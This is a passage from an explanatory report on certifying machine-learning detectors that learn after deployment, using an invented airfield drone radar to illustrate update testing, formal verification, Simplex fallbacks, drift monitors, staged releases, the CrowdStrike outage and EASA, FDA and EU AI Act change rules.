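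For ten updates, the tree contains at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible models. The simplest way to keep the total chance of a wrong approval below 5% is to divide 5% by 1,023:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 ÷ 1,023, and therefore n ≥ 988

One set of 988 drones could then test ten updates, with no misses allowed, and each further update would add about 69 drones. Ten fresh sets of 299 would take 2,990 drones and give weaker protection, because each set would have its own 5% chance of a wrong approval. The paper's procedures need less data than this simple division because they use the similarity between successive updates.

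This protection fails if anyone looks at the individual results. The engineers diagnosed version B by looking at which small drones it missed, so the 40 small drones in that test set are no longer suitable for approving its replacement. The engineers need a separate set for diagnosis.

### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can make a detector worse even if every test result is correct. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may be approved because it is almost as good as an existing one, and then become the comparison for the next drug, so each new drug can be slightly worse than the last.

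Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for medical software. An update was acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the medical term for detection rate) nor its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) was more than 5 percentage points worse, and at least one was better. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped with each update. Every update was acceptable, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower.

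For the hypothetical radar, eight such steps would reduce detection from 95% to 90% and raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 6%. On the 9,800 birds in the test set, that would be 588 false alarms instead of 98.

Whether an approval policy prevents this depends mainly on which earlier version each update has to match. Feng and colleagues found that comparing each update only with the latest approved version led to consistent decline on both measures. Comparing updates only with the original version did badly in a different simulation, where the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between decline and recovery. Under that policy, later versions could lose the improvements and still be approved, and the results were much like those from approving every update.

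Feng and colleagues' more careful policies compare each update with every version approved so far. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals in any recent period by giving the developer a budget of permitted error. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the developer gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past. One of the two policies also rewards a developer whose model proves better than the previous benchmark. Both policies prevented the decline and reportedly still approved most of the useful updates.

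However, the guarantees of these corrections assume that the patients and the data source stay the same, which *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) gives as their weakness. Drift is often the reason for updating a detector, so the guarantees are weakest when developers most want to use them. A fixed set of old recordings keeps the test data the same for every version, but the recorded tracks gradually stop resembling current traffic.

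Feng and colleagues also allow separate measures for subgroups. Without a separate measure for each size of drone, any of these policies could approve version B.

### What a proof can cover

Tests check particular inputs, while formal verification uses mathematics to show that something holds for every input in a stated range. Take a toy network with two units, which scores a track by its speed v in metres a second while all other inputs stay fixed:

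u₁ = max(0, v − 12)

u₂ = max(0, 12 − v)

score = 0.9 − 0.05u₁ − 0.05u₂

The verifier must prove that the score is at least 0.60 at every speed from 8 to 16. It first calculates that units u₁ and u₂ each lie between 0 and 4, so the score is at least 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.50. This bound is too low to prove the property, but the true minimum is higher because the two units never both reach 4 at the same speed. So the verifier splits the range at 12. Below 12, u₁ is zero and the score is at least 0.70. Above 12, u₂ is zero and the same bound holds. This proves the property for every speed in the range, including those nobody tested.

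Larger networks need many more splits. Each unit can be zero or active, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers can rule out most of them in groups, but the work can still grow very quickly with network size.

Suppose an update changes both weights of 0.05 to 0.06. The old proof no longer applies, but a verifier can still start from the split at 12. It gets a bound of 0.66 on each side and finishes without repeating the failed first attempt. Reusing the split doesn't assume that the property still holds. If the update had changed the weights to 0.08, the bound would be 0.58, which is the score the network actually gives at 8 metres a second.

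*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool built on this principle. It keeps the splits that worked for the old network, drops those that helped little, and recomputes the bounds with the new weights. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting again on updated image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only 300 units each. The updates included rounding the weights to fewer digits, which changes a network very little. Three months of online learning could change the weights much more, and the old splits might then be little help.

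Engineers cannot yet verify whole modern systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe problems with scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large models. It recommends concentrating proofs on smaller components and the interfaces between them, where engineers can state what correct behaviour is.

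The specification problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. Engineers can easily specify that the drone score must stay above the threshold whenever each pixel of a recorded spectrogram changes by at most 2%. This defines a precise set of inputs that a verifier can search. The requirement to detect every drone covers all the spectrograms a drone could produce, from any angle, in any weather, with any propeller. Nobody has a formula for that set, and such a formula would itself be a drone detector that the airfield could use in place of the network. Zheng and colleagues describe the same gap for cars, where safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them instead of pixels.

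Proofs for each of the 40 recorded small drones would therefore cover only small variations on those recordings. They could show that a little noise won't hide those drones, but not that the radar will find one approaching from a new direction. A proof also applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong, as Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993.

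### When an explanation could save tests

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a system that, after a change, sorts the claims in a safety argument into valid, invalid and uncertain, so that engineers redo only the last two groups. So far they have built only the part that supports the original design, with a nuclear inspection robot as the example. The sorting relies on traceable links, which a neural network's weights lack. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that carrying evidence over from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components because nobody can explain the models well enough.

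An interpretability tool could help by identifying which tracks a change affects. Suppose the engineers repair version A, and comparing the networks from before and after the repair suggests that it affects only tracks slower than 8 metres a second with faint rotor modulation. If that is right, the old test results still apply to all other tracks. If the approval requires 299 drones in each of eight combinations of size and weather, and the affected tracks all fall in one combination, the engineers could fly 299 drones instead of 2,392.

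An explanation alone doesn't justify that saving, because people in the experiments described earlier often failed to find planted faults with these tools. But the engineers can test the claim easily, because they only have to check that the two versions agree outside the affected region, without knowing what any of the tracks were. If 18,000 new tracks from outside the region produce no disagreement, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the versions disagree on fewer than about 1 in 6,000 such tracks. If 2% of these tracks are drones and, in the worst case, every disagreement is on a drone, the versions disagree on at most about 0.83% of drones. The repaired version's miss rate outside the region is then at most about 0.83 percentage points higher than version A's.

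The explanation identifies the region, and engineers gain confidence in it from the comparison. They have to define the region before they see the new recordings, in terms they can measure on any track. They should also stage flights just outside it, where a mistake in the boundary is most likely to show. Version B would fail the test because the eight large drones it newly detects lie outside the region where it stopped detecting small ones.

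Agreement between two versions is also easier to specify for a proof than "detects every drone", because the specification doesn't have to refer to drones. A verifier would have to show that the two scores never differ by more than a set amount within a range of inputs. The developer can design the software so that an update affects only certain inputs. If the old network stays frozen and a small added network runs only when speed and modulation fall in the affected region, ordinary code review can confirm that nothing changes outside that region. Code review can't confirm this when online learning adjusts weights throughout the network.

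If an update has no such barrier, engineers could estimate φ from how often earlier claims of confinement held up. Developers would need to record the failures as well as the successes. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected such figures even for formal proofs, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

The comparison of unlabelled tracks takes little enough effort to repeat every night, but the engineers should always compare the new version with the last one that went through full testing. If they compared it with the previous night's version instead, an allowance of 0.83 points a night could add up to 8.3 points in ten nights.

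## Limiting and monitoring a detector that keeps learning

A nightly comparison shows how far a learning detector has moved from its last tested version, but it doesn't limit the harm a bad change could do in the meantime. Engineers can also certify the limits around the learning component instead of the component itself. They accept that the component may go wrong and show that the rest of the system will keep the consequences tolerable. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, so that a learned component can propose actions but a verified mechanism controls whether they take effect. After an update, engineers may avoid re-verifying the whole system if they can show that the new component still meets the requirements that the parts around it depend on.

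For the invented radar, one limit might allow the learned classifier to add alarms near the runway but never to cancel one raised by a fixed rule. Engineers can confirm this by reviewing ordinary code, and it stays true whatever the classifier learns. How much the limit protects the airfield depends on how many drones the fixed rule catches.

### An advanced component, a simple one and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they are running. The usual protection at the time was to run several copies of a program and take a majority vote, which led to what they called the upgrade paradox. With three copies, upgrading one has no effect because the other two outvote it, but upgrading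 two makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

Simplex pairs an advanced program that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting task. A fast, unverified program can rearrange the items in a list but can't add, change or delete any. A small verified checker tests whether the items are in order. If the fast program finishes late or its list fails the check, a slow verified program sorts the items instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, so engineers can replace that program without repeating the proof.

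Commands to a machine are harder to check, because nobody may know the ideal command. Simplex therefore allows a command only if it would keep the machine within the range that the trusted controller can keep stable. Otherwise the switch rejects it and the trusted controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws, by then in use for over 25 years. Engineers still have to verify that the advanced program can't corrupt the trusted one, that the trusted one always runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults they have assumed.

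### Why a missed target defeats the switch

This design suits a controller that learns but is a poor fit for a detector. Sha and colleagues assumed that the system can observe the state of whatever it controls. An aircraft's instruments, for example, show its speed and attitude whether or not the controller is working properly. At the airfield, the state is whether a drone is present, and the system relies on the classifier to determine that. If the classifier misses a drone, the switch receives the same input as it would if no drone were there.

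The fallback is also a problem. A controller can switch to a safe action such as braking, but a detector has no output that is always safe. Reporting nothing could hide a drone, and reporting a drone on every track would close the airfield. The switch therefore needs another source of information about the target.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) added such a source to self-driving cars. They had looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the automated system failed to detect a vehicle or barrier in its path, and in the fourth it ignored a pedestrian after changing its classification of her. Their second detector applies fixed geometric rules to laser range measurements (lidar) and doesn't classify what it finds. Under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where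 k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. The car brakes if this detector finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed and a collision is possible.

The guarantee also sets a speed limit, because the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the available stopping distance. In one simulation, with a = 7.5 metres per second squared and L = 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.7 metres per second, about 64 km/h. That speed gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres.

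The team also tested the second detector on real recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to one vehicle that the detector had split in two, so they counted none as misses. But they judged these cases themselves. The same vehicle can also appear in many consecutive frames, which makes the result weaker evidence than a test on 7,565 separate obstacles would be.

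A cautious second detector can make the car stop unnecessarily. To reduce these stops, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the trusted detector use lane positions from the learned software, which safety standards normally prohibit. The paper proves that borrowing an output preserves the original guarantee if neither the borrowed function nor the one being checked depends on the other. Lane detection met this condition, but a processing step that feeds the learned obstacle detector would not, because a fault there could affect both detectors.

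In simulations with an unnoticed obstacle in the next lane, the car completed 1 of 10 runs without lane information and 7 of 10 with it. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the learned software alone and always stopped with either protected version. These results assume stationary obstacles and working sensors. If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, using the lane positions can increase the risk of a crash.

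The same condition applies at the hypothetical airfield. A second classifier that receives the radar's filtered tracks would share any fault in the filter, but a camera would not. Suppose version B misses 20% of small drones and a camera misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 6%. If distance makes the same drones hard for both to detect, so that the camera misses 60% of the drones that version B misses, together they miss 12%. Running version A alongside version B, as described earlier, protects against what version B has forgotten but not against drones that neither version recognises.

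### Monitors and their delays

A second sensor may be too expensive or cover only part of the airfield, so engineers also use run-time monitors that look for indirect signs of trouble. The simplest checks whether each input is inside the operational design domain, for instance whether the rain is no heavier than in testing. But an input can be unfamiliar even when every measured condition is normal. To catch such inputs, Goodman and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Autoencoders trained on digits rotated within a narrow range made larger rebuilding errors as the digits turned further outside that range, so the team could use the error to measure unfamiliarity without labels.

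A confidence monitor checks the classifier's scores, for example by measuring the gap between the two highest. It can flag a close decision between "bird" and "drone", but not a drone that the classifier confidently labels as a bird.

Drift monitors combine many inputs, because a small change may be invisible in any one of them. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose the airfield averages the strength of rotor modulation over each day's 200 tracks, and writes z for the number of standard deviations by which that day's average exceeds its usual value. The monitor then updates a running sum:

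S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, here 5. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls. If z is 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.2 over a week, S takes the values 0.7, 1.0, 2.0, 1.9, 3.0, 4.4 and 5.1. The alarm sounds on the seventh day, although no day was two standard deviations above normal.

| Lasting change in the daily average | Average days to an alarm, threshold 4 | Average days to an alarm, threshold 5 |
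|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 168 | 465 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 74 | 139 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 27 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 8 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays the detection of a large change by only two days. These standard figures assume that the daily values are independent and follow a normal distribution. In practice, false alarms would probably be more frequent, because bad weather can affect several days in a row.

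CUSUM would be nearly useless for detecting the fault in version B. Suppose the monitor follows the average drone score, and learning has lowered the scores of small drones by 0.4. These drones make up 0.4% of tracks, so the overall average falls by only 0.0016. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the daily average has a standard deviation of about 0.0106, and the fall is about 0.15 of that. At threshold 5, even a larger change of 0.25 standard deviations takes 139 days to detect on average. A separate sum for small drones would detect the fault faster, but the airfield would first need another way to tell which tracks are small drones.

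### The naval framework

Goodman and colleagues combined several kinds of monitor in one prototype, which they hope to use to track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. The prototype has several small networks, each trained for different conditions, and a manager network that weighs their outputs using seven kinds of trust score, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A run-time monitor compares these scores with the requirements and can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

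*A Framework for Certification of Continuous Learning Systems* (O'Shea, 2022), a set of slides on the same project, describes how the system stores an image for retraining if none of the networks has a good score for it. Images that the system classifies confidently gradually replace the original training data. At an airfield, images that it classifies confidently but wrongly could therefore be used for training with the wrong labels.

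New parameters that pass the prototype's checks can replace the current ones if the current ones have failed the standards, or if the new ones perform better and the designers have allowed replacement for that reason alone.

The evidence so far comes from the rotated-digit trials described earlier, in which retraining helped only when the digits turned slowly. The network that scored 22% on strongly rotated digits was trained on only 80 images. For the adaptation trials, the team trained the system on rotations of 0 to 20 degrees, then kept turning the incoming digits further. In the slow trials, the system that replaced its old data quickly kept working over a wider range of rotations. The monitor issued warnings between steps 50 and 60 for the system that replaced its data slowly and for the one that didn't adapt.

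Each result from the adaptation trials is an average of only three runs. It's also unclear how fast is too fast, because the paper's rate for the fast trials, 10 degrees per step, falls within its range for the slow ones, 5 to 20 degrees. Certifying engineers would most like to know when the system will stop meeting its requirements. The design includes a component to predict this, but the team left testing it to future work.

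### Gates for new versions

The naval replacement rules are an example of a gate, a set of checks that new parameters must pass before anyone relies on them. The gate for the invented radar could begin with shadow running, in which the candidate version processes live tracks alongside the approved one but its outputs go only to a log. Engineers can then concentrate on the tracks where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree as often as A and B did, that would be 63 tracks in every 10,000, few enough to compare with camera footage.

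The candidate must also pass a fixed set of regression cases, which are recordings of targets that earlier versions got wrong or that are especially important. The set would include the six small drones that version B lost. Engineers have to keep these recordings out of the training data, because otherwise a candidate could pass by memorising them.

In a staged release, the manufacturer installs the candidate at a few airfields before the rest. The length of each stage should depend on how many confirmed drones have flown past. Suppose the manufacturer flies 20 small drones past the first radars and stops the release if they miss three or more. This test has a 79% chance of stopping a version that misses 20% of small drones, and an 8% chance of stopping one that misses 5%. Twenty days without a complaint would be much weaker evidence, because operators rarely find out about a missed drone.

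If the release goes wrong, the manufacturer needs to roll back to the previous version by restoring the old parameters. It also has to remove the suspect data, or switch learning off until someone has checked it, because a system that kept the 19 wrong labels and resumed learning from them could repeat the same mistake.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

New data can change how approved software behaves even when the software doesn't learn. CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells a program called a sensor that detects attacks on Windows computers. On 19 July 2024, it released new detection content for the sensor. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. The update made more than 8 million computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

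CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the content as patterns for the sensor to match; it was not learned. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls it "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI. The company puts each new sensor release through Microsoft's certification programme for Windows, using the content files current at the time. Later content reaches the sensor without changing the certified code.

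In February 2024, CrowdStrike had added a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because all the tests and the first releases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The July content required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, reached an invalid memory address and crashed. Because this part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

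The company checked the content before releasing it, but its validation program used the definition with 21 fields, while the sensor supplied 20. The radar's manufacturer could make a similar mistake by testing new parameters on a developer's computer when the airfield's processor rounds them differently.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. This limits what the changing part can do, because it prevents the same crash whichever entry the content refers to. The company also added tests that require a specific value in each field, and it now tests all new content before release. It sends new content first to a small trial group and then to successively larger groups, with time between stages to collect data and the option of rolling back. Customers can choose when and where to install it.

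A staged release works well against this kind of fault because a crashed computer is obvious within minutes. If the July content had instead failed to recognise an attack, the first group of computers would have kept running and the release would probably have continued.

### Updating a safety argument in service

Approval normally depends on a safety argument, a structured set of claims with the evidence for each. If the detector or its surroundings change, the written argument may contain claims that are no longer true. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany have proposed two ways to use data collected in service to update confidence in a claim.

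Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as clear days and foggy dawns, and keep a separate count for each. After r successes and s failures, with their usual neutral starting assumption, the estimated success rate and the remaining uncertainty are

estimate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

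In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates moved close to the true rates. The team also tested an image detector on road scenes. Across all conditions, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22, which gives an estimate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083, about a thousand times that of the overall figure. An engineer could respond by restricting use of the detector in fog or by collecting more foggy images. For the radar, the situations would have to cover drone size as well as weather, because averaging over all drone sizes in each kind of weather would hide version B's fault.

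CUBICS treats the failure rate in each situation as fixed and never discounts old evidence, so it is a poor match for a detector that keeps learning. Suppose the radar finds 950 of its first 1,000 small drones, then gets worse and finds only 80 of the next 100. The estimated detection rate is 1,031 ÷ 1,102, or 93.6%, even though the current rate is 80%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving older evidence less weight in future versions.

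*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to respond to failures much faster. Its example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks that found 2,334 cones and missed 106 before deployment, a detection rate of 95.7%. If ten bad frames simply counted as ten more misses, that rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

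Their method groups the frames into windows of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. For each window, the method first adds the new evidence to what is already known, which reduces uncertainty. It then applies a penalty, moving some of the belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the violations. Confidence therefore rises slowly over good windows but drops immediately after a bad one. The researchers deliberately gave up the standard rules of Bayesian updating to get this effect, so the result is better suited to triggering a response than to estimating a failure rate.

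In a driving simulator, belief in the claim fell when the detector missed several cones, then recovered slowly. Belief grew during a stretch without violations. A short night-time drive provided little evidence, so some uncertainty remained. The researchers suggest that a loss of confidence could prompt retraining or more human oversight. They also suggest that engineers could act only if the loss persists, to avoid overreacting to one bad window.

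Both methods depend on knowing when the detector has missed something. The simulator contains the position of every cone, and people had labelled the road scenes in advance. At the airfield, a missed drone would enter the record as an ordinary silent track, so confidence in version B could rise with every drone it missed. To prevent this, someone would have to use a camera to identify what produced a random sample of silent tracks, then update the claim about missed drones using only those results and the staged flights.

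## Rules for approving changes after deployment

A repaired detector is no longer the product that an authority approved, so someone has to decide whether it needs a new approval. Manufacturers would put off repairs if every change needed one, but without any such requirement, version B of the invented radar could stay in service on version A's certificate. European aviation guidance sorts changes by kind. US medical rules and EU product law depend more on whether the manufacturer planned the change in advance, and US defence rules call for some retesting after any change.

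### Four kinds of change to a frozen model

EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, applies only to models that developers train offline and freeze at the time of approval. It lists 55 objectives and shows which apply again after each of four kinds of change. For the objectives that don't apply again, the developer can reuse evidence from the original project.

| What changes | Example | Objectives that apply again, of 55 | Main evidence the developer can reuse |
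|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | 43 | The design of the network and most of the requirements |
| Application | A model that detects only aircraft is reused to detect drones | 55 | None |
| Development environment | The developer moves to a newer version of the training software | 38 | The data |
| Inference platform | The model moves to a new processor | 25 | The data and the training |

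The counts show how much of the paperwork the developer has to reopen, but not how much work that takes. Moving the radar to another airfield means collecting and labelling new tracks, which could take more work than everything else on the list. Moving to a new processor doesn't affect the training evidence, but the developer has to show again that the converted model performs as it should.

Most of the explainability objectives also apply again. Those on displayed confidence, monitoring and recording apply after all four changes, and the one on documenting methods for explaining the model applies after every change except a new processor. But these objectives concern only the new version, so a developer could meet them without describing how or why it differs from the old one.

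None of the four columns exactly fits the most common update, in which the developer retrains the model on newer recordings while the airfield, task, tools and processor stay the same. The nearest match is transfer learning, where a developer trains an existing model further for a new or adapted task. EASA then applies nearly every objective for data, training and implementation. The developer can take credit for existing explanations of the original model, but must add to them to account for the newly trained one. This is the closest EASA comes to asking for an explanation of a change, and an explanation of the new model alone would probably be enough.

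A detector may also need more evidence even when it has not changed. For example, if controllers begin to rely more heavily on the radar, a new safety assessment might move its software from level 4 to the more demanding level 3. The developer must then meet the additional objectives for level 3, reusing the old evidence where it is good enough and reconstructing what is missing.

### Online learning in aviation

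A manufacturer can still seek approval for a radar that learns in service, even though the guidance excludes such systems. It would have to agree on every criterion with the authority, because there are no published objectives to start from.

The coming European rules don't seem likely to change this soon. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website for drone pilots, the proposal excludes online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

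EASA did not mention online learning when it announced Proposed Issue 03, which widens the concept paper's scope in other respects. The issue adds reinforcement learning, but that does not necessarily cover online learning, because a developer can train a model by trial and reward in a simulator and freeze it before approval. EASA also calls this the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, so manufacturers have no later issue to wait for.

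The rulemaking is unfinished. EASA took comments on NPA 2025-07 until 10 March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. The second proposal matters for the invented radar because the first is mainly for the areas of aviation named in the AI Act, while EASA's terms of reference for the whole task also include aerodromes and their safety-related equipment.

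SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard to accompany the rules, titled *Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment Implemented with Machine Learning* (ARP6983 / ED-324). According to their slides from an August 2025 FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the joint committee dated from 2019 and had published a statement of concerns about machine learning and a taxonomy, so the standard itself was still unpublished.

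The US position is similar. The FAA's 2024 roadmap accepts "learned" systems if each new version goes through safety assurance, and leaves "learning" systems to research. Applicants on either side of the Atlantic have a route to approval for offline updates. Those who want online learning must either turn it into a series of offline updates or persuade the authority that the parts around the learning component limit the harm it can do.

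Authorities will still have to deal with changes in service, because even frozen models are subject to drift. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For a frozen model, the answer will often be an update, and the manufacturer will then have to consult the table of changes again.

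### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes before they happen. Normally, a medical device manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model could often have that effect, so a manufacturer that retrains every few months might spend much of its time on submissions.

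In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers the option of submitting a pre-agreed change plan, which US law calls a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a further submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts.

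The first part describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on images from another make of scanner. "Improve performance over time" would be too vague. The changes also have to keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for software that detects lung tumours couldn't extend it to broken ribs.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and their acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users. The manufacturer sets the criteria before it has a new model, which stops it from choosing a test that the model happens to pass. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install the change.

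In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers what the changes might do together. Two changes that are harmless separately can interfere with each other, for example if one alters the images that the other was tested on.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It tells the user how to move the probe and judges whether the image is good enough. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, almost three years before Congress put plans for future modifications into law, and later singled it out for having one. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that identifies how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the protocol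 must give the measures, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis that the manufacturer will use.

The 2022 law also protects against one form of the decline through successive approvals described earlier. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer of the new device must compare it with the version from before those changes. The law does not provide this protection between versions within a single plan, so the manufacturer has to include it in the acceptance criteria.

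The FDA judges changes mainly by performance results. It expects manufacturers to tell users that the device may change, and to update the labelling after each change with what they modified and how the device now performs. This information would have helped the airfield's operators a good deal. But manufacturers don't have to explain why the new model behaves differently from the old one. Alex London, who argued for judging medical AI by its proven accuracy, would presumably approve of leaving that out.

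The guidance allows changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another, so a plan could in principle cover online learning, which EASA's guidance can't. But the protocol has to contain a test that the software can run by itself on every new version, using reliable labels, and few detectors get such labels while in service.

### Planned and unplanned changes under the AI Act

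The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Article 43(4) allows a pre-agreed change plan for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, and the instructions for use must describe the changes that organisations using the system should expect.

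How much this permits depends on how the provider writes the plan. Suppose the Act's full rules applied to the invented radar, and the manufacturer had written that the radar "will adapt to local traffic using operators' feedback". The manufacturer could argue that it had planned every step from version A to version B, but the exemption covers changes in performance only if the provider also determined those in advance. The manufacturer surely didn't intend a fall from 95% to 80% on small drones, but if the plan gave no figures, it would be hard to settle whether the exemption covered that fall. If the manufacturer had specified at least 95% for each size of drone, version B would clearly be outside the plan.

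Article 43(4) determines only whether a change requires a new assessment. A planned change that does not require one can still break the rules, because the requirements for accuracy and robustness continue to apply. If planned learning made the system inaccurate, the provider would still have to correct it.

Article 15(4) separately requires developers of systems that learn in service to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Version B created such a loop by learning from dismissed alarms. Camera checks on a random sample of tracks would be one suitable measure.

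Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products under the EU's aviation law. Instead, aviation rules have to take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 15 is in that section, so aviation rules should include its duty to deal with feedback loops. Article 43 is in a later section, so its exemption for planned learning doesn't automatically carry over. Aviation rules could therefore make online learning harder by imposing the duty without including the exemption that makes such learning possible.

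The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment to the EU AI Act had postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The Act requires providers to describe a change beforehand and then to remain compliant, which they will mostly show with test results. It doesn't require them to explain a change after it has happened.

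### Drift that nobody put on the list

A list of planned changes suits updates that arrive one at a time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which change in a less orderly way. These systems plan tasks such as processing refunds or deploying code, and carry them out with software tools. An agent can accumulate memories and adjust to feedback, so its behaviour may shift even when nobody has released a new version.

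The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But it is hard to tell when adaptation that the provider anticipated becomes a substantial modification. Each day's shift may be too small to count, and no single day marks the change from the assessed system to a different one. Nannini and colleagues also cite earlier legal scholarship on the Act's assumptions of discrete products and static risks. They add that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on changes in behaviour during operation. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

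That conclusion depends mostly on the drift being untraceable. If a radar has the nightly copies and hashes described earlier, its manufacturer can find the date when it left the planned range. The argument is therefore much weaker for a detector with those records than for one without them.

Even with perfect records, though, a plan that lists changes doesn't suit gradual learning, because the manufacturer can't list in advance what the radar will learn from birds that haven't arrived yet. It can instead define a region of acceptable performance, with a limit for each type of target, and measure every version against the approved one. Article 43(4) seems to allow this, because it refers to performance as well as to the system itself. It isn't yet clear whether assessors will accept a region in place of a list.

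### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. An example might be a camera that stops a saw when a hand comes too close. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess products in this category.

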